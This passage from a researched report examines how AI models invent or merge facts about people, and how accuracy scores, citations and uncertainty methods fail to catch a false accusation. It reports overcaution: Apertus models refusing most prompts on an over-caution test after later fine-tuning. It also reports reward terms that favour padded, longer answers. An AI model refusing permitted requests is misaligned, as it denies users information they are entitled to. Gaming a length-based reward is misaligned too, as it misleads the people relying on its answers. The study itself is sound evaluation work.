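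The 2023 figures may be somewhat too low. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people checked 786 claims from biographies and could use the whole internet. An automated version of the 2023 method agreed with them on only 70 percent of the claims, mainly because it missed true claims that weren't on the person's Wikipedia page. For example, in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it missed the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

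Models have also improved. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the same 183 people. They used a more accurate automated check, which searched Google for evidence when Wikipedia did not support a claim. Evidence supported 94.5 percent of the claims in biographies of about 100 words. Part of the difference from 2023 comes from this more generous check.

### Why later claims are less accurate

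Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate in all three systems. They suggested that this happens because early facts, such as nationality and profession, appear more often in training data, and because an early error may lead to further ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared explanations of this kind. They first asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that accuracy fell from 94.5 percent at about 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. At the lower rate, a biography with 60 claims would contain about six errors. They then tested three possible causes:

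- **Error propagation.** Earlier errors might cause later ones. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but errors further apart were unrelated. The researchers also put mistakes into the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. The accuracy of the second sentence barely changed, from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and that of all later sentences went from 90.8 to 91.2 percent.
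- **Long context.** The model might become less accurate simply because it has more text to take into account. GPT-4o wrote about 200 words on each person's career after a section on early life or personal life. Lengthening the earlier section from roughly 100 words to more than 400 changed the accuracy of the career section by no more than about 0.3 points.
- **Facts exhaustion.** The model might run out of reliable facts. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a single topic, it was less accurate than when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5 and 85.4 percent. The other pairs of topics gave similar differences.

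Only the last test supported its explanation. In one example, the 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly gave 2010 as the year he became Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh, while the 200-word version gave 2009.

Error propagation may still matter for accusations. A wrong birth date affects little else in a biography, but a model that invents a conviction may go on to invent a prison sentence, as in the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. An average over all kinds of error could hide this effect. The evidence for facts exhaustion is also indirect, since the researchers observed GPT-4o's answers but not its stored knowledge. If the researchers are right, a model would run out of reliable facts about Tolvay within a sentence or two, and asking for a full biography would make it more likely to invent some.

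### Error rates for questions about people

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives one of the few published error rates specifically for questions about people. Its test, PersonQA, compares a model's answers with publicly available facts.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

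The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1, but twice as many false ones. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, and that smaller models such as o4-mini have less knowledge of the world. It does not explain what happened on the remaining questions, which the models presumably declined to answer. If so, o3 answered more questions than o1 and got 36 percent of them wrong, compared with 25 percent for o1. Knowing more about people does not by itself make a model safer if the model also guesses more often.

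Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, could not find further details about PersonQA, so outsiders cannot tell how famous the people were or whether the errors were serious. OpenAI's description of the test also does not mention web search.

A short search found no 2026 error rate for questions specifically about people. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 has no PersonQA results. It instead covers conversations in which users had reported a factual error. On these, the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, makes slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeats the reported ones much less often. The conversations cover every subject, and OpenAI chose them because they were prone to errors, so they do not give a typical error rate.

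*FactNet* (2026), a benchmark built from a large database of facts, comes closer. GPT-4o answered 65.8 percent of its English questions about relations involving people and organisations correctly and 31.7 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 2.5 percent. The model is two years older than the benchmark, so these are not current rates.

Newer models still differ greatly in how often they guess. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, a newsletter article by karozieminski, reports hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of those it failed to answer correctly. It was 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The test does not specifically concern people, but a similar tendency to guess would be dangerous in a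 biography.

### A test for defamation of private people

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, tested directly for partly true accounts of private people. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who looks up a real person and receives damaging information that is partly wrong.

In one part of the test, the testers used a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would accept and describe a lawsuit that did not exist. In the other, they looked for answers that had enough correct information to identify a private person but gave that person a false biography. They tested by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and chose Serbian to represent languages with less training data.

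The models refused to write most of the biographies. The remaining answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. The models also almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results varied greatly across languages and names, so a test in English with a few names could easily miss a problem.

Xu and colleagues give no counts of names, prompts or failures, so readers can't calculate an error rate. They say the models did better than other widely used open models but give no figures for this. The developers had filtered personal information out of the training data, which may have left the models with fewer correct details to include in false biographies.

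The refusals may also reflect a general tendency to refuse. On a separate test of excessive caution, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6 percent of prompts after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5 percent after the last. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, but the increase shows that later training can make a model refuse far more often. Refusing to discuss Tolvay keeps a model from accusing her of fraud, but also from correctly saying that she is a pharmacist.

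### An autobiography checked against a real life

A second test has detailed numbers but concerns only one person. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a book of 366 short daily entries that OpenAI models wrote about her life in the first person, mostly in summer 2025. The models received a template, two sample entries with personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records.

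An AI auditor then compared the main scene of each entry with two memoirs, published writing, talks and other records.

| Verdict | Meaning | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | the records confirm the scene | 12 |
| Weak | a real person or setting, but an invented scene | 227 |
| Unverified | the records contain no basis for the scene | 108 |
| Contradicted | the entry makes a false claim about her life | 19 |

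The records did not confirm 96.7 percent of the scenes. Some of these may still be true, because many real events leave no record. The records contradicted 5.2 percent. Some entries gave her children she does not have, and others described a car accident in adulthood, although her real one happened in her teens.

The largest group resembles a partly true biography, in which the employers and places are real but nobody could confirm the scenes. Most of the verified scenes concerned her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or were stories she had told in public for years. This fits the idea that models recall often-repeated facts and invent rarer ones, although often-repeated facts are also the easiest to find in the records.

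Renze repeated the test with newer models on 60 of the days. Without her records, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no scenes that the raters could verify. With excerpts from the records and an instruction to use only confirmed material, GPT-5.4 produced 10 (p = 0.0013). Supplying documents helped, as search helped PerplexityAI, but the raters still could not verify the other 50 scenes. The raters saw only excerpts, so they may have missed evidence for some of these.

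The task encouraged invention because its template required a personal anecdote for every day of the year, which is far more events than most records contain. A chatbot answering "Who is Heather Renze?" has no such quota. AI systems also assigned the verdicts, and Renze personally settled only four points. Two further AI raters each checked 60 entries and agreed with the original verdicts on whether a scene was verified in 95 and 98 percent of cases, but such agreement is easy to reach when almost no scenes are verified. They agreed on the exact verdict in only 63 and 82 percent of cases, mostly because the line between "weak" and "unverified" was unclear, so the size of the largest group is uncertain.

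### Separate figures for central and peripheral claims

None of these evaluations reports separate error rates for central and peripheral claims. Min and colleagues give every claim the same weight, and PersonQA gives one overall rate per model. FactNet separates dates, relations, quantities and places, but a date of birth and a date of conviction would fall into the same group. The Apertus test focuses on damaging claims, but its report has no numbers.

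Other classifications sort claims by the evidence for them instead of their consequences. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model receives three facts about a user, completes a task for them and then sorts its own claims about the user into stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. An invented hobby and an invented crime would both count as fabrications.

It is therefore unknown whether models get central claims wrong more often than peripheral ones. They may get some central claims right more often, such as Tolvay's profession, which may appear in dozens of documents, while her school may appear in only one. The false conviction is also a central claim, but no document supports it. An average over all central claims would combine the profession with the conviction, so a useful evaluation would need a separate figure for accusations.

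## Why common accuracy scores miss a false central claim

The usual way to score the accuracy of a long answer gives an accusation no more weight than a hobby. It comes from Min and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 under the name FActScore. An evaluator splits the text into atomic claims, checks each one against a chosen source and reports the share that the source supports:

> FActScore of a text = supported claims / all claims

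A model's FActScore is the average over the texts it writes. Prompts that it declines to answer do not count.

If the source supports all nine correct claims about Maren Tolvay, her biography scores 9/10, or 0.9, despite the false fraud conviction. Without the conviction but with a wrong birth year, it would score 8/9, or about 0.89. The version that accuses an innocent woman of fraud therefore scores slightly higher than the one that only gets her birth year wrong. Adding ten more correct details to the version with the accusation would raise its score to 19/20, or 0.95.

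Min and colleagues state their assumptions that every claim carries equal weight, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this pairing meets the three assumptions reasonably well.

They also had a good reason to give partial credit. Some earlier methods gave a text zero if any claim in it was unsupported, so a text with two thirds of its claims supported scored the same as one with a tenth supported. The share of supported claims is more useful for comparing models, but it hides rare, serious errors. If a chatbot invented a conviction for one in every 500 people, and each biography had ten claims, the inventions would lower its average score by only 0.02 percentage points.

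Having people check a biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each claim using passages from Wikipedia. For each system they tested, the best variant came within 2 percentage points of the human score. But wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average, so a close match does not mean that the individual judgments are right. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, and a checker with that tendency could accept a false accusation.

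Researchers still judge newer scoring methods against the equal-weight share. *TriQua* (2026) compares several methods on 157 ChatGPT biographies by how closely each method's scores match the share of claims that human annotators found supported. A method that heavily penalised a fabricated criminal conviction would do worse in such a comparison.

### How trivial and repeated claims raise the score

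Anyone can raise a FActScore by adding claims that are true but trivial. If Tolvay's biography also stated that she is a person, has a job and lives in England, it would score 12/13, or 0.92.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far this can go by training two models to write either obvious facts about people or the same easy facts over and over. The models were Mistral 7B, a small open model, and GPT-2, which is older and much smaller. The table also shows the scores after applying Core, the team's remedy.

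| Model | What it wrote | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B | obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2 | obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2 | repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Even GPT-2's biographies, when they stated obvious facts, scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model needs at least one correct fact about a person to repeat.

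Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions had higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core decides which claims count before anyone checks them. It gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it is:

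> weight = −log P(claim, given what is obvious)

"What is obvious" is a list of statements that fit almost any subject of a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A claim's weight rises as its probability falls, from about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. Core then keeps the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. A minimum share of the claims it keeps must also follow from the original text, because splitting a text into claims sometimes introduces errors.

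In the padded biography, Core would drop "is a person" because it is obvious, and "has a job" and "lives in England" because "is a pharmacist" and "lives in York" imply them. That leaves the original ten claims and a score of 0.9. The conviction has a large weight because it is surprising, but Core uses the weights only to choose which claims to keep, and then counts each kept claim equally.

Such weaknesses matter more when developers use a score to train a model, because training then favours whatever raises the score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five training methods meant to improve accuracy. The reward in one of them, FactGRPO, includes this term:

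> supported claims / (1 + all claims)

A biography with ten claims, one of them false, scores 9/11, or 0.82, while one with twenty claims, two of them false, scores 18/21, or 0.86. This part of the reward therefore favours the longer text even though it contains more false claims. In the reproduction, 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were supported by evidence but irrelevant to the request. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

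### Answers with one vital error

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a single important error changes the usual accuracy scores. It used 6,733 questions from six datasets: 3,733 open-ended questions, including 500 requests for biographies, and 3,000 questions with one correct answer.

GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each question and then made two altered copies. One left out the most important information, and the other falsified it, with as few other changes as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified answer began by calling him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache, but it still mentioned the Chiricahua Apache later in the same sentence. Wanner and colleagues call this collection VitalErrors.

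The false claim lowered the average FActScore by 4.8 percentage points for open-ended questions and 6.0 points for single-answer ones, or about 6 and 7 percent of the original scores. Leaving out the vital information made almost no difference to the score. The drops are small because the original answers contained about 29 and 22 claims on average, so one false claim should lower the score by only 3 to 5 points. The measured drops were slightly larger, probably because some alterations affected more than one claim.

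To make such errors more visible, Wanner and colleagues proposed a set of measures called VITAL. GPT-4o labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important, according to how much it helps to answer the question and regardless of whether it is true. Two measures then use only the vital claims:

> vital precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims
>
> error flag = 1 if any vital claim is unsupported, otherwise 0

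Two more measures cover omissions. For these, GPT-4o lists the facts in the source documents that a good answer should include, and marks the vital ones:

> vital recall = vital facts that the answer includes / all vital facts on the list
>
> omission flag = 1 if the answer lacks any vital fact, otherwise 0

The table's results are percentages. Each flag's figure is the share of answers that received it. "Ordinary recall" is the share of all listed facts, vital or not, that the answer includes.

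| Questions | Measure | Original answer | Vital information missing | Vital information false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Open-ended | Error flag | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Open-ended | Ordinary recall | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Open-ended | Vital recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Open-ended | Omission flag | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
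| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Single-answer | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Single-answer | Error flag | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Single-answer | Ordinary recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Single-answer | Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Single-answer | Omission flag | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

For single-answer questions, vital precision fell by 24 points when the vital claim was false, about four times as much as FActScore did. For open-ended questions, which include the biographies, vital precision fell by only 7 points. Open-ended answers contained about 11 vital claims on average, compared with 4 in single-answer ones, so one error still had little effect on the score.

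The error flag appeared on 90 percent of the falsified answers to single-answer questions and 45 percent of the originals. If half the answers in a batch were falsified, about two thirds of the flagged answers would be falsified. For open-ended questions, the figure would be 58 percent. Some flags on the originals were correct, because GPT-4o had written those answers and nobody had removed its mistakes. GPT-4o also made the alterations, labelled the claims and checked them, so any blind spot it has could affect every stage.

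If the vital claims in Tolvay's biography are her profession and the conviction, only her profession is supported, so vital precision is 0.5 and the error flag is 1. The omission measures would not reveal the false claim. If her profession is the only vital fact in the source documents, the biography leaves out nothing vital, so vital recall is 1 and the omission flag is 0.

### Who decides which claims are vital

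VITAL ranks claims by their relevance to the question, not by the harm they could do to Tolvay. Someone who asks who she is might want to know her home town and her degree, so GPT-4o could label these as vital too. If it marked four of the ten claims as vital, roughly the share in the open-ended answers, and the conviction was one of them, vital precision would be 0.75 and the error flag would be 1. If the conviction was not among the four, the biography would get a perfect score and no flag.

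Wanner and colleagues write that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most in a biography, and they leave open where numerical weights should come from.

They also say that errors in vital information reduce trust more than peripheral errors do, but they did not test this with readers. In the mock trial with the bank teller, both kinds of contradiction hurt her credibility about equally. How much an error reduces trust in a text is also a different question from how much it harms the person described.

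Other researchers weight claims by how often models make them. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, have three strong models answer the same question. A claim that appears in all three answers gets a weight of 4, one that appears in two gets 3, and one that appears in a single answer gets 2. The score is then:

> weighted precision = total weight of true claims / total weight of all claims

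This could make a false accusation count for less. Suppose Tolvay's profession appears in all three models' outputs, each of the eight peripheral details appears in two, and the invented conviction appears in one. The true claims then have a total weight of 4 + 8 × 3 = 28, and the conviction has a weight of 2. Her biography scores 28/30, or 0.93, which is higher than its FActScore.

Agreement between models may still be a sensible guide to what an answer about a well-known subject should include. Two reviewers' ratings of answers to 50 questions from a general benchmark correlated fairly well with a score that combined weighted precision and coverage (r = 0.70).

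Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use a language model to rate facts from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central they are to the topic. They convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them:

> importance = α × relevance + β × salience

The numbers α and β determine how much each rating counts. Jafari and colleagues apply these weights only to facts that the answer should have included. They still count all the claims the answer makes equally, so the false claim that Tolvay was convicted would again count for one tenth.

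These scores distinguish claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it fails to support. This helps with a wrong birth year, which a document can contradict, but it helps less with an invented criminal conviction, because documents rarely rule one out.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems, weights errors by harm. Experts rate possible actions from 1 to 9 for appropriateness, and mild, moderate and severe errors then have weights of 1, 8 and 24. If the false conviction counted 24 times as much as each of the other claims about Tolvay, her biography would score 9/33, or about 0.27.

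Such weights are partly arbitrary. The medical multipliers were chosen to keep the ranking of AI systems stable, so they do not measure how much worse a severe error is. For biographies, somebody would also have to decide how serious an invented conviction is compared with an invented illness or bankruptcy. Defamation law is a starting point for that decision, but it does not provide numerical weights.

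Instead of weighting errors within an accuracy score, a developer can test for the harm separately, as in the Apertus defamation test. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a poor result could have blocked the models' release, but the developers released them partly because other widely used open models did worse. This comparison does not establish how many false accusations would be too many.

### True claims about different people

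A biography can also be false even if every claim in it is true of somebody. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Meta's open model Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer who was born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Each claim had support on one of the two pages, so the biography had a FActScore of 100 percent, although it described a man who never existed.

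To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average), and called the set AmbigBio. For each name, they gave a model five short passages from Wikipedia and told it to write a biography using only those passages and citing them.

One result began by describing John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in 1935, but then listed the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third as his. Its FActScore was also 100 percent.

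Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps. An evaluator first puts claims into the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they were about the same person. The evaluator then finds the real person who best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that person's page alone:

> D-FActScore = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / all claims

Here s₁ is the number of claims in the first group that the matching person's page supports, s₂ is the same count for the second group, and so on. The John Hemming biography reads as if it were about one man, so all its claims form one group. The biography's D-FActScore was 71 percent.

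Human annotators checked 100 texts from each of three models. The last two columns compare how many people each text seemed to describe with how many people its facts came from.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People apparently described | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
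| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person, while Llama almost always wrote as if there were only one. Llama had a higher FActScore than Tulu because it was good at copying sentences from the passages, but Tulu was better at telling people apart and had a higher D-FActScore.

An automatic version of the test covered all 500 names and five models, and showed smaller gaps of 1.5 to 8.6 points. It probably missed some mergers, since it gave the Llama texts that people had also checked a D-FActScore of 86.4 percent, compared with 78.4 percent from the human check. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters did barely better than the one with 13 billion. These models date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current chatbots.

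Suppose that another Maren Tolvay really was convicted of fraud, and a chatbot adds her conviction to the pharmacist's biography. If the evaluator accepts any source with the right name, the FActScore rises from 0.9 to 1. D-FActScore would match the biography to the pharmacist, because nine of its ten claims fit her, and would count the conviction as unsupported. The result would be 0.9 again, because D-FActScore also weights every claim equally. A score would have to both detect the merger and reflect how serious it is.

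Zhao and colleagues describe a step in a later method, called SAFE, that makes each claim name its subject. This step does not help to detect a merger, because both women have the same name.

Correct citations do not prevent mergers either. In the Hanley biography, the birth year could be followed by a link to the swimmer's page and the year of death by a link to the other man's page, and each link would support its claim. A reader who followed both links might notice the mistake, but a score based on checking each citation separately would not reflect it. Chiang and Lee make this argument in principle, because their models' citations were not good enough to provide an example. On average, the citations fully supported only 55 to 73 percent of sentences.

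Readers may learn even less from whether a sentence has a citation. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from PerplexityAI, 36.0 percent of supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6 percent of unsupported ones.

Private people who share a name are probably harder to tell apart than the people in AmbigBio. Wikipedia gives each namesake a separate page, often with a label such as "swimmer" in the title, and the models could see these labels. Chiang and Lee discuss a doctoral student without a Wikipedia page. An evaluator would have to work out which professional profile and publications belong to the same student, perhaps by following links between them, and some pages contain too little information to do so.

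A system can also look for namesakes before it writes. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that compiles material about experts and tries to avoid combining people who share a name, such as an economist and a basketball coach. It runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name is ambiguous. If so, the user chooses the right person, or the program stops if no user is present. This check is meant for notable people. For Tolvay, a search might return only the news reports about her namesake's trial, and the program would have no evidence of a second Maren Tolvay.

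## How a model can mark which claims are grounded

An accuracy score describes a whole text, but someone reading Maren Tolvay's biography needs to know which of its ten claims to rely on. A system can help by marking each claim separately. The mark can mean either that a source supports the claim or that the model assigns it high confidence, which usually means the model would produce the same claim again.

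A model can be confident in a claim that no source supports, or unsure of one that a source confirms. A chatbot might name rowing every time someone asks about Tolvay's hobbies, even if no page about her mentions it. It might also name a different first employer each time until a search finds the right one. Confidence is weak evidence for an accusation, because a model can invent the same crime repeatedly.

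| Method | What it measures | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Source links | whether a page supports the claim | a link or a quoted passage |
| Repeated sampling | whether the model gives the same answer again | a score or colour on the claim |
| Internal probes | signs inside the model that it would give the same answer again | a score or colour on the claim |
| Worded confidence | the model's stated or learned confidence | words such as "probably" |
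| Leaving claims out | whether the claim's score passes a threshold | a shorter text |

### Links from each claim to a source

To check a link, a system has to open the page and confirm that it supports the whole claim and concerns the right person. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, tells its checker to mark a claim as partly supported if the cited page supports only part of it. A page that gives Tolvay's birthplace but not her birth year would only partly support "born in Halifax in 1978". The checker must also judge the cited page alone, even if another page would prove the claim.

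In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. A language model made the last two judgments. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the sentence |
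|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only glances at a cited page will seldom notice a problem, because the page nearly always exists and usually covers the topic. More searching made the citations worse. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, 79 percent of its citations supported the sentence, but with 150 uses the share fell to 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 to 58 percent. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages.

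These figures may be somewhat too low because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, possibly including some it wasn't meant to cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since.

Google's AI Overviews have a similar problem. The AI start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald, reports that accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches. Oumi also checked the answers with AI, which can make mistakes.

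The number of links is not a good guide either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant correlation between how often they cited sources and how accurate they were (ρ = 0.31, p = 0.54), although six models are too few to rule out a correlation.

A link that passes every check still shows only that somebody published the claim. The journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post claiming he had won a hot dog eating championship, which he had made up. A day later, Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory. Anyone with a grudge against Tolvay could publish an accusation in the same way, so an accusation needs a source with some authority, such as a court record or an established newspaper.

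A claim about a crime also needs a stricter identity check than a claim about a hobby. If a 2024 court report gives the defendant's age as 31, she cannot be the pharmacist born in 1978. If the report gives only a name and "of York", the system cannot tell whether she is the right woman and should not use the report. The system must also check who did what. An article by Martin Bernklau about a trial contains his name and a crime, so it would pass a check for topic alone, but it does not support the claim that he committed the crime.

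*AIstorian lets AI be a historian* (2025) describes a system that checks its claims while it writes historical biographies. After writing each sentence, it compares every atomic claim in it with the documents it has retrieved. If support is missing, it corrects or rewrites the sentence before writing the next one. This could stop it from adding further false details to an invented claim, such as a prison term for an invented conviction.

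### Asking the model again

When no source is available, a system can test whether the model gives the same answer repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and have another model sort them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so differences in wording do not matter. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

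> SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ is the share in the second, and ln is the natural logarithm. The original version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, but counting the answers worked about as well.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times why Tolvay went to court. Five answers describe a fraud, three a theft and two an assault. The entropy is then

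> −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten different stories would give an entropy of 2.30 nats, while ten identical stories would give 0, even if all ten were false.

Researchers often evaluate such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

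Farquhar and colleagues also applied it to 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other biographical coverage online. A model turned each claim into questions that the claim might answer, because regenerating a sentence could change its topic, for example from the person's family to their job. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

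This procedure is harder to use for accusations. For Tolvay's conviction, a natural question is "What was Maren Tolvay convicted of?", which assumes she was convicted, so every answer might name a crime. Asking whether she has a criminal record avoids this, but the entropy of the four answers can still be the same whether most of them support or contradict the claim. If the biography reports a conviction and all three new answers deny it, the split is 3 to 1 and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If two new answers repeat the accusation and one denies it, the split and entropy are the same. A mark therefore also needs to reflect how many answers agree with the claim.

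Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change from one attempt to the next, not for errors that a model repeats. Repeated errors are common. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that for about 12 percent of one small model's wrong answers, all ten samples were identical. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

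Li and colleagues trained models to vary their wording more while keeping the meaning the same. Afterwards, the meaning varied mainly when the models were wrong, which made errors easier to detect. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B's AUROC rose from 0.705 to as much as 0.759, still far from a perfect score of 1.

### Reading the model's internal state

Sampling many answers is slow and expensive. A *probe* is a small network that instead estimates uncertainty from the numbers inside a model as it processes an answer. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained one to find the claims in an answer and give each an uncertainty score from 0 to 1. Their main experiments used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and about a tenth of the prompts asked for biographies. They created the training data in three steps:

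1. Qwen answered each prompt once by always choosing the most probable next word, and then 20 more times with some randomness.
2. Another language model split the first answer into claims. For each claim, it decided whether each of the 20 other answers supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it.
3. Each claim received a label equal to the share of contradictions among the answers that took a position:

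> label = contradicting answers / (supporting answers + contradicting answers)

The probe then learned to predict the labels from Qwen's internal state during the first answer. Once trained, it needs only the first answer and adds less than 3 percent to the running time. The labels don't draw on any outside source, so SpanUQ estimates how consistent the model is, not whether evidence supports the claim.

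SpanUQ predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.939. The best method that compared sampled answers scored 0.808, but it was at a disadvantage because it gave every claim in an answer the same score. Human judgments provide a more useful test. Annotators found that 18.6 percent of claims were wrong. Removing the 20 percent of claims that SpanUQ rated most uncertain lowered the error rate to 10.5 percent.

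At those rates, 1,000 claims would contain 186 errors. Removing the 200 most uncertain claims would eliminate about 102 errors and 98 correct claims, leaving about 84 errors among the other 800. The probe is therefore useful for deciding which claims to check, but a claim it leaves unmarked may still be wrong.

Qwen wrote a biography of the actor John Derek that got his birth name, birth date and parents wrong but included correct claims about his career. SpanUQ gave the false claims scores between 0.89 and 0.95 and the correct ones 0.03. Across biographies, it did almost as well for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views a month (0.937) as for those with more than 100,000 (0.953). But even the less popular group had Wikipedia pages, unlike most private people.

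The probe has the same weakness as the samples it learns from. If Qwen repeats a false claim in all 20 answers, the label is 0, and the probe learns to treat that claim as certain. The label also ignores answers that do not mention the claim, which is a problem for accusations. Biographies rarely say that somebody has no convictions, so an invented conviction may go uncontradicted. Suppose the first answer says Tolvay has a conviction for fraud, two of the 20 others agree, and 18 never mention a criminal record. The label is 0 / (2 + 0) = 0, the same as for a claim that all 20 support.

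A probe also needs access to the model's internal state. Researchers can build one for an open model, but only the developer can build one for most commercial chatbots. SpanUQ required training a new probe for each model.

### Putting confidence into words

A model can also express its confidence in ordinary language, such as "she probably went to Ashgrove School". The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to get such wording by asking for it in the prompt or by training the model to produce it.

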